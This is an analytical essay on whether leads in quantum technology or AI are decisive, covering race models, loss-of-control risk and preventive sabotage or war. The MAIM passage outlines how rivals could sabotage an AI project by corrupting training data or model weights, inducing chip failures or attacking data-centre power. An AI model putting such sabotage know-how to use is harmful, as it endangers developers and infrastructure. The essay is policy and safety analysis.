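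In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines. The navy did not know that Britain was reading its messages, but the change shut the codebreakers out of that traffic for about ten months. Meanwhile, German codebreakers were reading much of the Allied convoy traffic. The historian Harry Hinsley, who had worked at Britain's codebreaking centre, estimated that the war would have lasted two to four years longer without Ultra, the intelligence from decrypted enemy messages. Such estimates are uncertain, but even on his estimate, Ultra shortened the war but did not decide who won.

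A quantum codebreaker would face an enemy better prepared than Germany, which trusted Enigma. Governments have known about Shor's algorithm for decades and already have a replacement for the ciphers it breaks. Old recordings of encrypted messages could still be valuable. In the American project Venona, analysts worked for decades on Soviet messages from the 1940s. They exposed several important spies, including the nuclear physicist Klaus Fuchs, which hurt the Soviet Union but did not threaten its survival.

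The first machines would also be slow. One cat-qubit machine would take 3.14 days to break an RSA-2048 key, so in a year it could break only about 116 of them, or perhaps 8,500 elliptic-curve keys at about an hour each. Federici expects the leading country to put "essentially all encrypted data" at risk, but an intelligence service would have to choose its targets, because modern web connections usually create a new key for every session. Some keys would be very valuable, such as one that signs updates for millions of computers.

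### Sensing

Quantum sensors could most plausibly give an early military advantage in navigation. An enemy can jam or fake the signals from GPS satellites. A vehicle without those signals can estimate its position by measuring its own acceleration and rotation, but small errors accumulate. An accelerometer wrong by a ten-thousandth of normal gravity puts a vehicle about 180 metres off course after ten minutes. One a hundred times as accurate puts it less than two metres off. Atoms can serve as very stable accelerometers, and other quantum sensors can measure local magnetism or gravity for comparison with a map.

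The CSIS commission considers quantum sensing the best answer to the vulnerability of GPS, and CNAS says American sensors are entering field trials and early military use. If GPS were unavailable, a force that had them could keep its missiles and aircraft on course while its enemy's drifted. But the enemy could still navigate by the stars, by matching the terrain below to a map, or with conventional instruments. Many quantum sensors are also large and fragile, which makes them hard to install in small weapons.

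Federici suggests that quantum sensors could also reveal submarines, which would matter more because submarines carry much of the major powers' second-strike capability. This would be difficult because a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting it from ten times as far away requires a sensor about 1,000 times as sensitive. Today's airborne magnetic detectors generally work at ranges of around a kilometre or less. At ten kilometres, even a perfect sensor would have to distinguish the submarine's field from changes in the Earth's field and the effects of magnetic rocks and moving seawater. Combining several sensors could remove some of that background, but a navy would still have to search an ocean thousands of kilometres wide.

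Gravity sensors are limited for a different reason. A submarine hovering underwater weighs the same as the water it displaces, so its overall gravitational pull is almost the same as that water's. Only the uneven distribution of its weight changes the gravity around it, and that change weakens quickly with distance. Quantum sensors may help a ship or aircraft locate a submarine that is already close, but they are unlikely to reveal submarines across whole oceans.

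Specialists differ on which country is ahead. Federici reports that experts regard the United States as the current leader, particularly in the sensors its military values most. In 2022 RAND found that China did not lead in any part of the field, but in late 2024 researchers at the Mercator Institute for China Studies thought China was closer to deploying some sensors. Both judgements could be right because there are so many kinds of sensor.

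### Communication

Quantum key distribution uses single photons to give two parties a shared secret key, which they then use to encrypt an ordinary message. If they detect an eavesdropper, they discard the key. The method does not depend on any mathematical problem being hard, so in principle it would remain secure even if someone found a way to break post-quantum cryptography.

China leads by a wide margin in quantum communications. It launched the first quantum communications satellite, Micius, in 2016, and in 2017 researchers in Beijing and Vienna used it to protect a video call. By August 2025 its ground network was more than 10,000 kilometres long and reached 80 cities. Federici traces part of this investment to the 2013 leaks about NSA surveillance, after which Chinese planners wanted communications that foreigners could not read.

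China's network is vulnerable between cities, where it relies on relay stations that decrypt each key and encrypt it again. Anyone who controls a station can read the keys. The network needs these stations because photons get lost in long fibres, and ordinary amplifiers would destroy the quantum information.

The NSA advises against quantum key distribution for US national security systems. The technique does not verify who is on the other end of the line, so users need a separate way to authenticate each other. It also requires special equipment, and flaws in that equipment can undermine the theoretical security. Because the parties discard their keys when they detect eavesdropping, an attacker can interrupt communication by interfering with the photons. British, French and German security agencies have raised similar objections and prioritize post-quantum cryptography.

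China's lead in quantum communication could make some of its messages harder for the United States to read, but it gives China no new way to read American ones. Post-quantum cryptography would also protect Chinese messages, at much lower cost. Being second in quantum communication therefore poses almost no danger to the United States.

### Whether quantum computing would speed up AI

Federici predicts that countries which integrate quantum technology with AI-driven research will "compound their advantages exponentially". If this happened, quantum computing would be far more important, but there is little sign that quantum computers would help much with training or running AI models.

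The cat-qubit machine would perform about 27,000 of its most demanding operations a second, while a single modern AI chip performs around a million billion simple operations a second. For many search problems, the best general quantum method cuts the number of steps to roughly its square root. Even if each quantum step took only one demanding operation, the quantum computer would have to run for about 16 days before it overtook one AI chip, and about 44 years before it overtook 1,000. Larger and faster quantum computers would do better, but AI training uses enormous amounts of data, which are slow to load into a quantum computer.

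Quantum computers offer a much bigger advantage on some problems, especially simulating molecules and materials. Simulating FeMoco, the cluster of atoms that some bacteria use to make ammonia from air, would take about 1,460 logical qubits and a billion demanding operations. This would require a machine similar in scale to one that could break encryption. Such simulations could eventually help engineers make better fertilisers, batteries or chips. Any benefit to AI would take years to pass through laboratories and factories, giving rivals time to learn from it.

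AI is already helping quantum computing more clearly than quantum computing is helping AI. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) uses language models to redesign the factoring circuit so that it needs fewer than a billion of its most resource-intensive operations, compared with 2.7 billion in 2019. Harvard University, Anthropic and the quantum company QuEra had language models design circuits for eight other tasks. This reduced the combined qubit and time requirements by a factor of between about four and more than 9,100, according to Lupa.cz's *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase*. These gains are still theoretical because someone must build the machine, but a large lead in AI could help a country develop a codebreaking quantum computer sooner.

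### How bad the worst case could be

The worst plausible quantum scenario is that a rival secretly builds a codebreaking quantum computer before a country has replaced its vulnerable cryptography. Suppose this happened in the early 2030s, while the country's power companies, hospitals and arms makers still trusted old digital signatures. The rival could read the government's messages about how it planned to respond to an attack, then forge updates, install its own software and switch systems off at the start of a war. That could contribute to a military defeat, which would be a catastrophe. The country could still disconnect machines and issue new keys, though this would be painful in wartime. Its nuclear deterrent would also probably survive, because the ability to break codes would not enable the rival to find or destroy its submarines.

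The official and semi-official warnings mostly describe smaller losses. CNAS calls the next three to five years "decisive", but it is referring to supply chains, markets and military advantage. It compares the risk to America's loss of chip manufacturing, which it considers extraordinarily difficult and costly to reverse. Losing an industry is harmful but not catastrophic. The CSIS commission wants the United States to double its federal investment to keep up with foreign competition. Federici consulted Google and Amazon, which both develop quantum computers. The companies behind the lowest qubit estimates would benefit from more public spending. Their technical work still deserves attention, especially since several of them use it to urge migration, which would make their future machines less useful for codebreaking.

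No lead in quantum technology looks like an existential risk on its own. Countries whose codes are broken can change their ciphers, and neither sensors nor secure communication can hold territory or subdue people. Quantum technology could contribute to human extinction or permanent domination only by helping to cause something else, such as a nuclear war or a biological attack. Giordano thinks that quantum simulation could shorten the work of designing toxins and other harmful compounds, though he expects it to remove obstacles more than to create new pathogens. Anyone who misused the technology could pose that danger, including someone in the leading country.

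## What race models say about speed and safety

Racing also makes sense only if going faster lowers the total risk, even though haste may make a country more likely to lose control of its own AI. That AI could then pursue aims nobody intended, and nobody could correct it. Countries have never raced to build superintelligence, so there is no record to show whether speed lowers the risk. Researchers have instead used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

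### Fear of losing as a cause of danger

Many later papers build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

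A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety s, the laggard can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the laggard because the leader succeeds with probability s. Or the laggard can overtake by setting its own safety just below s − D, which is worth almost s − D. It will hold back as long as

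s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result.

If the lead is 0.1 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. If enmity is 0.2, safety rises to 0.5. If enmity is 0.1 or less, the leader takes every precaution and still wins. The technology and the lead are the same in all three cases. The race becomes unsafe because the teams believe, as Bessent does, that losing would be catastrophic.

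Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, or fear of a rival's victory, but their derivation uses only the laggard's. The more the laggard fears the leader's victory, the less carefully the leader can proceed. An American government that wanted time for safety would therefore have a reason to make its own victory look less frightening to Beijing.

The formula also supports the case for a larger American lead, since doubling D doubles the level of safety the leader can maintain. But the model takes capabilities as given and does not cover how a country would widen its lead. If both sides work harder and advance equally, D stays the same. Measures that hold a rival back could increase D but also make the rival more afraid. If they raised the lead from 0.1 to 0.15 but doubled the rival's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.25 to about 0.19.

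### More competitors and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when there are more teams, or when teams know less about each other. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means capability matters more than cutting corners. The table applies their formulas with μ at 2 and enmity at 1.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
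|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A race is safest when teams don't know whether they are ahead or behind, because they then gain little, on average, from taking risks. Being slightly less careful makes a team slightly more likely to win, but it also raises the risk in every race the team would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and teams that know they are nearly level have the most.

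Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its model varies "decisiveness", which is how reliably a better score wins the race. A score advantage of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning if decisiveness is 6, and 88 per cent if it is 20. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners is then more likely to help a team win.

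Luck also affects whether openness makes a race safer. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that find they are far apart compete less hard, while those that find they are close abandon caution. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is larger only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy until decisiveness exceeds about 6, and more dangerous above that.

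The paper uses the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built rapidly in response. By 1961 Washington had learned that the Soviets had four, compared with its own 40. The paper's example of the danger of openness is the space race, in which the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent. Both cases show governments reacting to what they believed about a rival, but they are weaker evidence that engineers became less careful, which is what the model is about.

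Governments could not easily choose full openness about AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that existing assessments are imprecise. Two countries could look at the same test results and disagree about who is ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which both the winner's and the loser's tests can cause a disaster. This is closer to AI development, where several companies train and run powerful models at once. In such races, each side takes fewer precautions because its own care prevents only part of the danger.

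### Whether a country would race if its rival held back

People who consider a race inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither defected. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when this description is correct. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents shared dangers such as loss of control.

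Against a slow rival, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. Accelerating therefore pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Accelerating is always the better choice against a rival that is already accelerating, because the country bears the cost c whether or not it accelerates too. The table uses invented values of 10 for A, 2 for B and 0.25 for x, so the gain from accelerating alone is 2.

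| What happens | Country's payoff if c = 1 | Country's payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 6 | 6 |
| Only this country accelerates | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

With a cost of 1, each country accelerates regardless of what it expects the other to do, and each ends up with 5 instead of the 6 it would get if both stayed slow. With a cost of 3, a country prefers to stay slow if its rival does and to accelerate if its rival does, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable.

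Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence puts countries in the second situation, which they call a trust dilemma. They assume that building it would carry a real risk of war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home, even for the winner. A state that expected its rival to hold back would therefore prefer to hold back too. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the shared danger is that large. The disagreement is about whether a government would still want to race if it were sure that its rival would not, as it would in a prisoner's dilemma.

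A trust dilemma can still end in a race, since nobody wants to be the only one who waits. In the table's second case, a government should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman's example values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a mutual race at 1 and waiting alone at 0 (taking the column player's payoff first, as their definition requires). With those numbers, confidence of just over 11 per cent would be enough. Both cases are trust dilemmas, but theirs makes cooperation look much easier, and neither set of numbers comes from evidence.

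Abraham and colleagues extend their model to a series of rounds, with a chance that AGI arrives in each. Slower, safer development may bring better returns in the meantime, and these matter more the longer the wait. Suppose each country must choose one pace and keep to it, with the payoffs from the first case. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as it earns a country at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, the required difference is 1. Restraint is therefore easiest to sustain while AGI seems distant. Countries that can change pace may also cooperate by threatening to accelerate if the other side does, but the threat works only if they can detect cheating.

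*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, adds differences in strength between the two states. Each state can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. The model produces four possible situations. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If they are nearly level and fear each other more than catastrophe, both race. In between, they may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

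In a simplified case, a laggard would certainly lose if both states paused and would certainly win if it alone raced. If losing safely is worth nothing, the laggard should pause only if a catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. If losing safely is worth 30% as much as a safe win, because the winner shares some benefits or does not dominate the loser, the threshold falls to about 3.7, so reassuring the laggard again makes restraint easier.

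Roussel and colleagues derive their 15 per cent figure from surveys of AI researchers about the chance of very bad outcomes. They assume in their model that a pause would remove all of that risk, which is not necessarily true. Two of the seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, though the model also includes conditions in which a pause would fail.

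*Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of risky technology races, is more optimistic about laggards. It suggests that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable will not use a risky technology before it has caught up.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research makes steady progress. When the danger from outrunning that research is low, racing is stable, unlike lasting joint restraint. Racing remains a possible outcome even if safety research advances almost as fast as the companies can. Similarly, in the RAND model, a shared loss of 1 is too small to stop a race, even though the race leaves both countries worse off.

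### Why a race might raise the risk of losing control

The models so far assume that speed is dangerous, and Katzke and Futerman give reasons to think it is. A race encourages states to move people and computing power from research on controlling AI to making it more capable, and to accept riskier methods if they are quicker. The belief that superintelligence would overpower every other military also implies that AI's capability would rise very fast, since rivals would otherwise keep up. Developers would then have little time to find out whether methods that control today's systems still work on much stronger ones.

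Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing, but they first set out a serious reply from its supporters. Safety researchers may need access to highly capable AI, because findings from weaker systems may not carry over. Capable AI could also do some of the safety research itself. If most safety progress depends on capable AI, slowing AI development would slow safety research too, and the extra time would help little.

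The effect of slowing down therefore depends on how much safety research gains from time alone. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models this for competing companies, from the point when AI automates machine learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. At full speed, safety knowledge grows at a constant monthly rate, so each year of research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

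In one model, three racing companies take 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a common rule set the share of computing power that each could spend on capability research, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1 per cent. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without slowing the race, would reduce the chance only to 53.6 per cent. If one company chose to slow down on its own, its rivals would slow down by less, so the benefit would be much smaller than under a common rule.

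Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as illustrative. He then adjusts the strength of the competition until companies choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. The model can therefore show why companies might race at that speed, but it does not predict that they will. The common rule is also far stricter than the word "slower" suggests. By Gan's formula, to take 69 months, companies would have to cut capability research from 50 per cent of their computing power to roughly 0.06 per cent and rely on the growing supply of chips for progress. Halving research would add only about four months.

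Slowing down could be harmful. Some of the danger comes from training a stronger model, and some from having a powerful model in use. If all the danger came from having the model in use, and safety knowledge did not grow with time, a slower company would spend more months exposed to it. Gan's results depend on extra time improving safety, which supporters of racing dispute.

### An illustration of the trade-off

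Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 1, and every loss of control ends in extinction. Let a be the chance of losing control of AI, b the chance that a rival gains control of the country's future if that does not happen, and h how bad the rival's control would be compared with extinction. Then

total loss = a + (1 − a) × b × h.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Racing carries a 10 per cent chance of loss of control and a 20 per cent chance that the rival gains control. Slowing down cuts the first chance to 5 per cent but raises the second to 30 per cent.

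| How bad the rival's control is (h) | Total loss from racing | Total loss from slowing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.154 | 0.136 |
| 0.5 | 0.190 | 0.193 |
| 0.8 | 0.244 | 0.278 |

If the rival's control would be half as bad as extinction, racing and slowing both lose about 0.19. Racing is better if that control would be worse, and slowing is better if it would be milder.

Small changes in the probabilities matter as much. If slowing down alone reduced the chance of loss of control only to 8 per cent, because other developers kept racing, racing would be better whenever h was above about 0.21. If racing lowered the chance of the rival's control only to 25 per cent, slowing would be better unless h was above about 0.83. If both countries slowed together, so that the rival's chance stayed at 20 per cent, slowing would be better at every value of h up to 1. So whether the rival would also slow down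 matters at least as much as how terrible its victory would be.

The formula treats h and a as separate, but the model by Armstrong and colleagues implies they are connected. Enmity in that model measures how bad it is to lose. When both sides consider losing terrible, both cut corners, which raises the chance of disaster. A government that puts a high h into the formula and leaves a unchanged will make racing look better than it is.

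### What the models leave out

In all of these models, the chance of losing control, the value of being first and the harm of a rival's victory are inputs that the designers chose or took from other people's judgements. The models can show which beliefs would justify racing, but not whether those beliefs are true. Abraham and colleagues mention several assumptions that could change their results. The second country might gain more than the first by learning from the first country's mistakes. Haste might cause a minor accident that turned the public against AI and stalled the country trying to get ahead.

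Most of the models of international races also treat each state as one actor with one set of preferences. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide how fast their companies go. In practice, a company may race because it fears losing customers to a competitor in the same city, whatever its government thinks about China. An elected leader may fear being blamed for falling behind more than a disaster that might happen after they leave office. Two governments that both prefer restraint could still end up in a race if neither can restrain its own developers. Gan's model, by contrast, covers competition between companies but not between countries.

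In nearly all of these games, a state that falls behind can only race or hold back, but a real government might try to sabotage or attack its rival's programme.

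## Whether fear of being overtaken leads to sabotage or war

A lead in AI could provoke sabotage or preventive war (war to keep a rival from becoming stronger later) even if the lead isn't decisive, because a government that expects to fall behind needs only to believe that the rival's lead would be dangerous. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that AI would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, but they think adversaries who fear one might still take extreme measures to prevent it.

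Governments and intellectuals have considered such attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

### Why a promise may not prevent a war

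War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon explained why states sometimes fail to reach one. One reason, the commitment problem, is that a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Fearon doubts, though, that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence.

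Suppose two equally strong states each control half of something worth 100 points. One of them expects its share to fall from 50 to 10 once its rival has advanced AI. If it fights now, it has an even chance of winning all 100 points, but it loses 20 points to the war whether it wins or not. Fighting is then worth 30 points on average (half of 100, minus 20) and waiting is worth 10, so it fights.

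The rising state would also get only 30 points from this war, so both would do better to keep the equal split forever. The rising state may sincerely offer to do so today, but nothing would stop it from demanding more later. Patell and Guest cite work by Robert Powell showing that such a shift in power can cause war even when both sides know each other's strength and motives perfectly.

The rising state could offer concessions before the shift in power. Suppose the 100 points accrue evenly over ten years and the shift comes after one year. Even if the rising state gave up everything for that first year, the declining state would collect only 19 points, less than the 30 it expects from war. If the shift took five years and the rising state gave up everything until then, the declining state would collect 55 points, so the two could make a deal. A fast intelligence explosion, which would make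 a short lead decisive, would therefore also leave little time for the concessions that might keep a frightened rival from going to war.

In this example the declining state would wait if it expected to lose more than 40 points in a war, and it would lose far more in a nuclear war. But a strike on a data centre would not necessarily start a nuclear war. Suppose the strike has an even chance of saving the 40 points, and the attacker would lose 500 in a nuclear war. Ignoring other losses, the strike is worthwhile only if the chance that it starts a nuclear war is below 4 per cent. If the attacker thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the rival's AI would shift the balance at all, the threshold drops to 1 per cent.

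When leaders insist, as Bessent did, that the loser of an AI race loses everything, an attack looks more worthwhile to anyone who believes them and expects to lose. The newsletter Import AI describes a resulting dilemma for people who advise governments. Officials need to understand how powerful AI may become, but convincing them makes war more likely.

Katzke and Futerman think a state could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its adversaries did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win. The first condition contradicts the premise that states race because they understand the stakes, and a project of the necessary size would be hard to hide. That leaves a close race, in which both sides think they could win. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, developers take the fewest precautions when the race is close. A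 larger lead might make the leader more careful but also make its rival more likely to attack.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation. Under MAIM, any state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project.

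The rivals would start with espionage, breaking into the phones and workplace messages of an AI company's staff. If they found something threatening, they would move to covert sabotage. An insider under pressure could tamper with training data or model weights, or hackers could make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performed badly. Because training runs are unpredictable, the developers might blame a bug. If this failed, the rivals could launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply. They could then bomb the data centre or its power plant, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. Finally, they could attack many data centres at once or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

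Hendrycks and colleagues claim that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is already the default relationship between the AI powers, because sabotaging a rival's AI project is relatively easy and defending one is hard. Burying a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Hackers and disloyal staff could still damage it. A rival would also have reason to attack, because it would be in danger whether the builder controlled its superintelligence or lost control of it.

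They do not expect the standoff to remain stable unless states manage it carefully. They recommend that states tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. States should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. The standoff would not last indefinitely, but it would give states time to develop better verification.

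The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak because the two threats have different triggers. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that has unmistakably happened, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike first because of what it thinks a rival's computers will soon produce. American companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, and no state has publicly disabled one of their projects to stop them. Rivals may not yet consider the projects dangerous enough to attack, but the record so far is hardly evidence that the threat deters anyone.

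### Whether the threat would work

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses MAIM for the research organisation RAND, and one of the three restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that there is no obvious point at which a state should attack, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war. They also argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The threat of attack might not slow AI development, they add, especially if one side thought it could finish before the attack came.

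The missing threshold is probably the most serious of these problems. AI systems could begin doing most of the research on their successors inside existing data centres, which would be harder to see than a missile launch. A rival might act too late if it waited for proof, or destroy a harmless project if it acted early. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. An earlier and more visible trigger, such as a limit on the compute in one place, would help, but states would have to agree on the limit and check compliance.

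It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet delayed the Iranian programme but did not end it. An AI company can keep copies of its data and model weights elsewhere and use them to restart after an attack. A defender of MAIM could answer that an attacker needs to hit only the few sites that train the best models, and that a delay of some months would let a close rival catch up. This is plausible for a single attack, but the attacker would have to strike again every time the target recovered.

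Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) for this view. Political leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

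These objections apply much more to bombing than to hacking. States already spy on each other's companies, and covert sabotage is inexpensive and easy to deny. It could happen often without deterring anyone, because an attack is a poor warning if the victim can't tell who carried it out. This uncertainty could also start a conflict by mistake. If an ordinary bug ruined an important training run, its developers might suspect a foreign attack, and their government might retaliate.

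### How likely an attack is

In a 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examined what makes preventive attack tempting and applied their analysis to AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analysed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

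That second finding contradicts the usual view that the desperate laggard attacks. The simple example suggests why it could be right. A state with a monopoly holds 90 points and expects to fall back to 50 when its rival catches up. If it has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war that uses up 20 points, fighting is worth 70, which is the same gain of 20 that the laggard had. But the leader already knows what AGI can do, while the laggard has to guess, and the leader's AI may reduce its losses from attacking. An American lead could therefore tempt Washington as well as Beijing to attack.

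RAND's game-theoretic study *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about sabotage. In its model, the United States and China would grow fastest economically if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. The possibility of "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. So does repeating the game, although repetition makes cooperation easier in many other models. The model starts from a prisoner's dilemma, however, so the mutual sabotage largely follows from that assumption. A trust dilemma of the kind Katzke and Futerman describe would leave room for mutual restraint.

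American analysts now openly discuss attacking China's AI programme. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the former White House official Jacob Stokes considers what the United States should do if China were about to reach AGI first. He wants the government to study diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, including strikes before China succeeds. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes thinks cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation and calls bombing the most dangerous option.

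TechRadar asks whether the same reasoning would entitle China to bomb American data centres. An angrier editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, equates talk of attacking civilian infrastructure with terrorism and warns that the think tank's ideas could become official policy. Stokes does not speak for the US government, and a newspaper editorial is weak evidence of what Chinese military planners think, but the editorial does show how easily one country's contingency planning can look like a threat to another.

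Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The strikes make further attacks on data centres easier to imagine, but Iran was not trying to stop an AGI project and did not hit the territory of a nuclear power.

An AI race could also contribute to a war that started over something else. Taiwan produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes how AI could cause unintended escalation by changing what states believe about the balance of power.

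Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House collection that most of the danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI, and that getting through it faster could make relations more stable. This would be a good reason to hurry if AGI made the balance of power clear and both sides could accept the result. If AGI instead left one side far behind, hurrying would only shorten the time available for a settlement.

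### Making restraint believable

A state that leads in AI and wants to avoid a preventive attack can try to convince its rivals that it will not use AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. Breaking a promise that would do the state serious harm today may do it little harm once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The people who made the promise may also leave office, or change their minds once they have overwhelming power.

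They divide costly signals into four kinds. A state can tie its hands, for example by making a public promise that would damage its reputation if broken. It can incur a sunk cost now, or an instalment cost later, regardless of what it does. Or it can incur a reducible cost, which it recovers only if it behaves well.

Sunk and instalment costs usually reassure rivals that a state is sincere, because a bluffer would not incur them. Patell and Guest explain that they fail here because a state that secretly plans to dominate the others has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack than a peaceful one does, so it would accept the same costs. Reputation helps somewhat, but a state that dominates everyone may care little about what others think. Reducible costs are therefore the most promising kind, if they are large enough.

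The United States could reassure rivals by placing many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and using them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This would deter an attack only if the United States valued the chips more than what it would gain by attacking, and it might use its new weapons to take them back.

"Foreclosure guarantees" would go further and make the attack impossible or very difficult. A state could limit itself to AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities or that refuse to help attack other countries. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, and rivals would need proof that the state had no secret systems. An apparently harmless AI might also invent something with military uses or help build a less restrained successor.

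Patell and Guest suggest more modest measures that the United States could take now. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how American models should behave, tighten congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes, and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Each measure is weak alone, and some could backfire by giving the impression that the United States expects to have such weapons soon.

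Weak measures may still be enough because rivals are uncertain. In the example, the declining state gets as much from waiting as from fighting if it sees a 50 per cent chance that the rising state will keep the equal split. If it sees only a 50 per cent chance that AI will give the rising state a decisive advantage, waiting is as good as fighting even without a promise to keep the split. The rising state also needs to show restraint only until its rival catches up.

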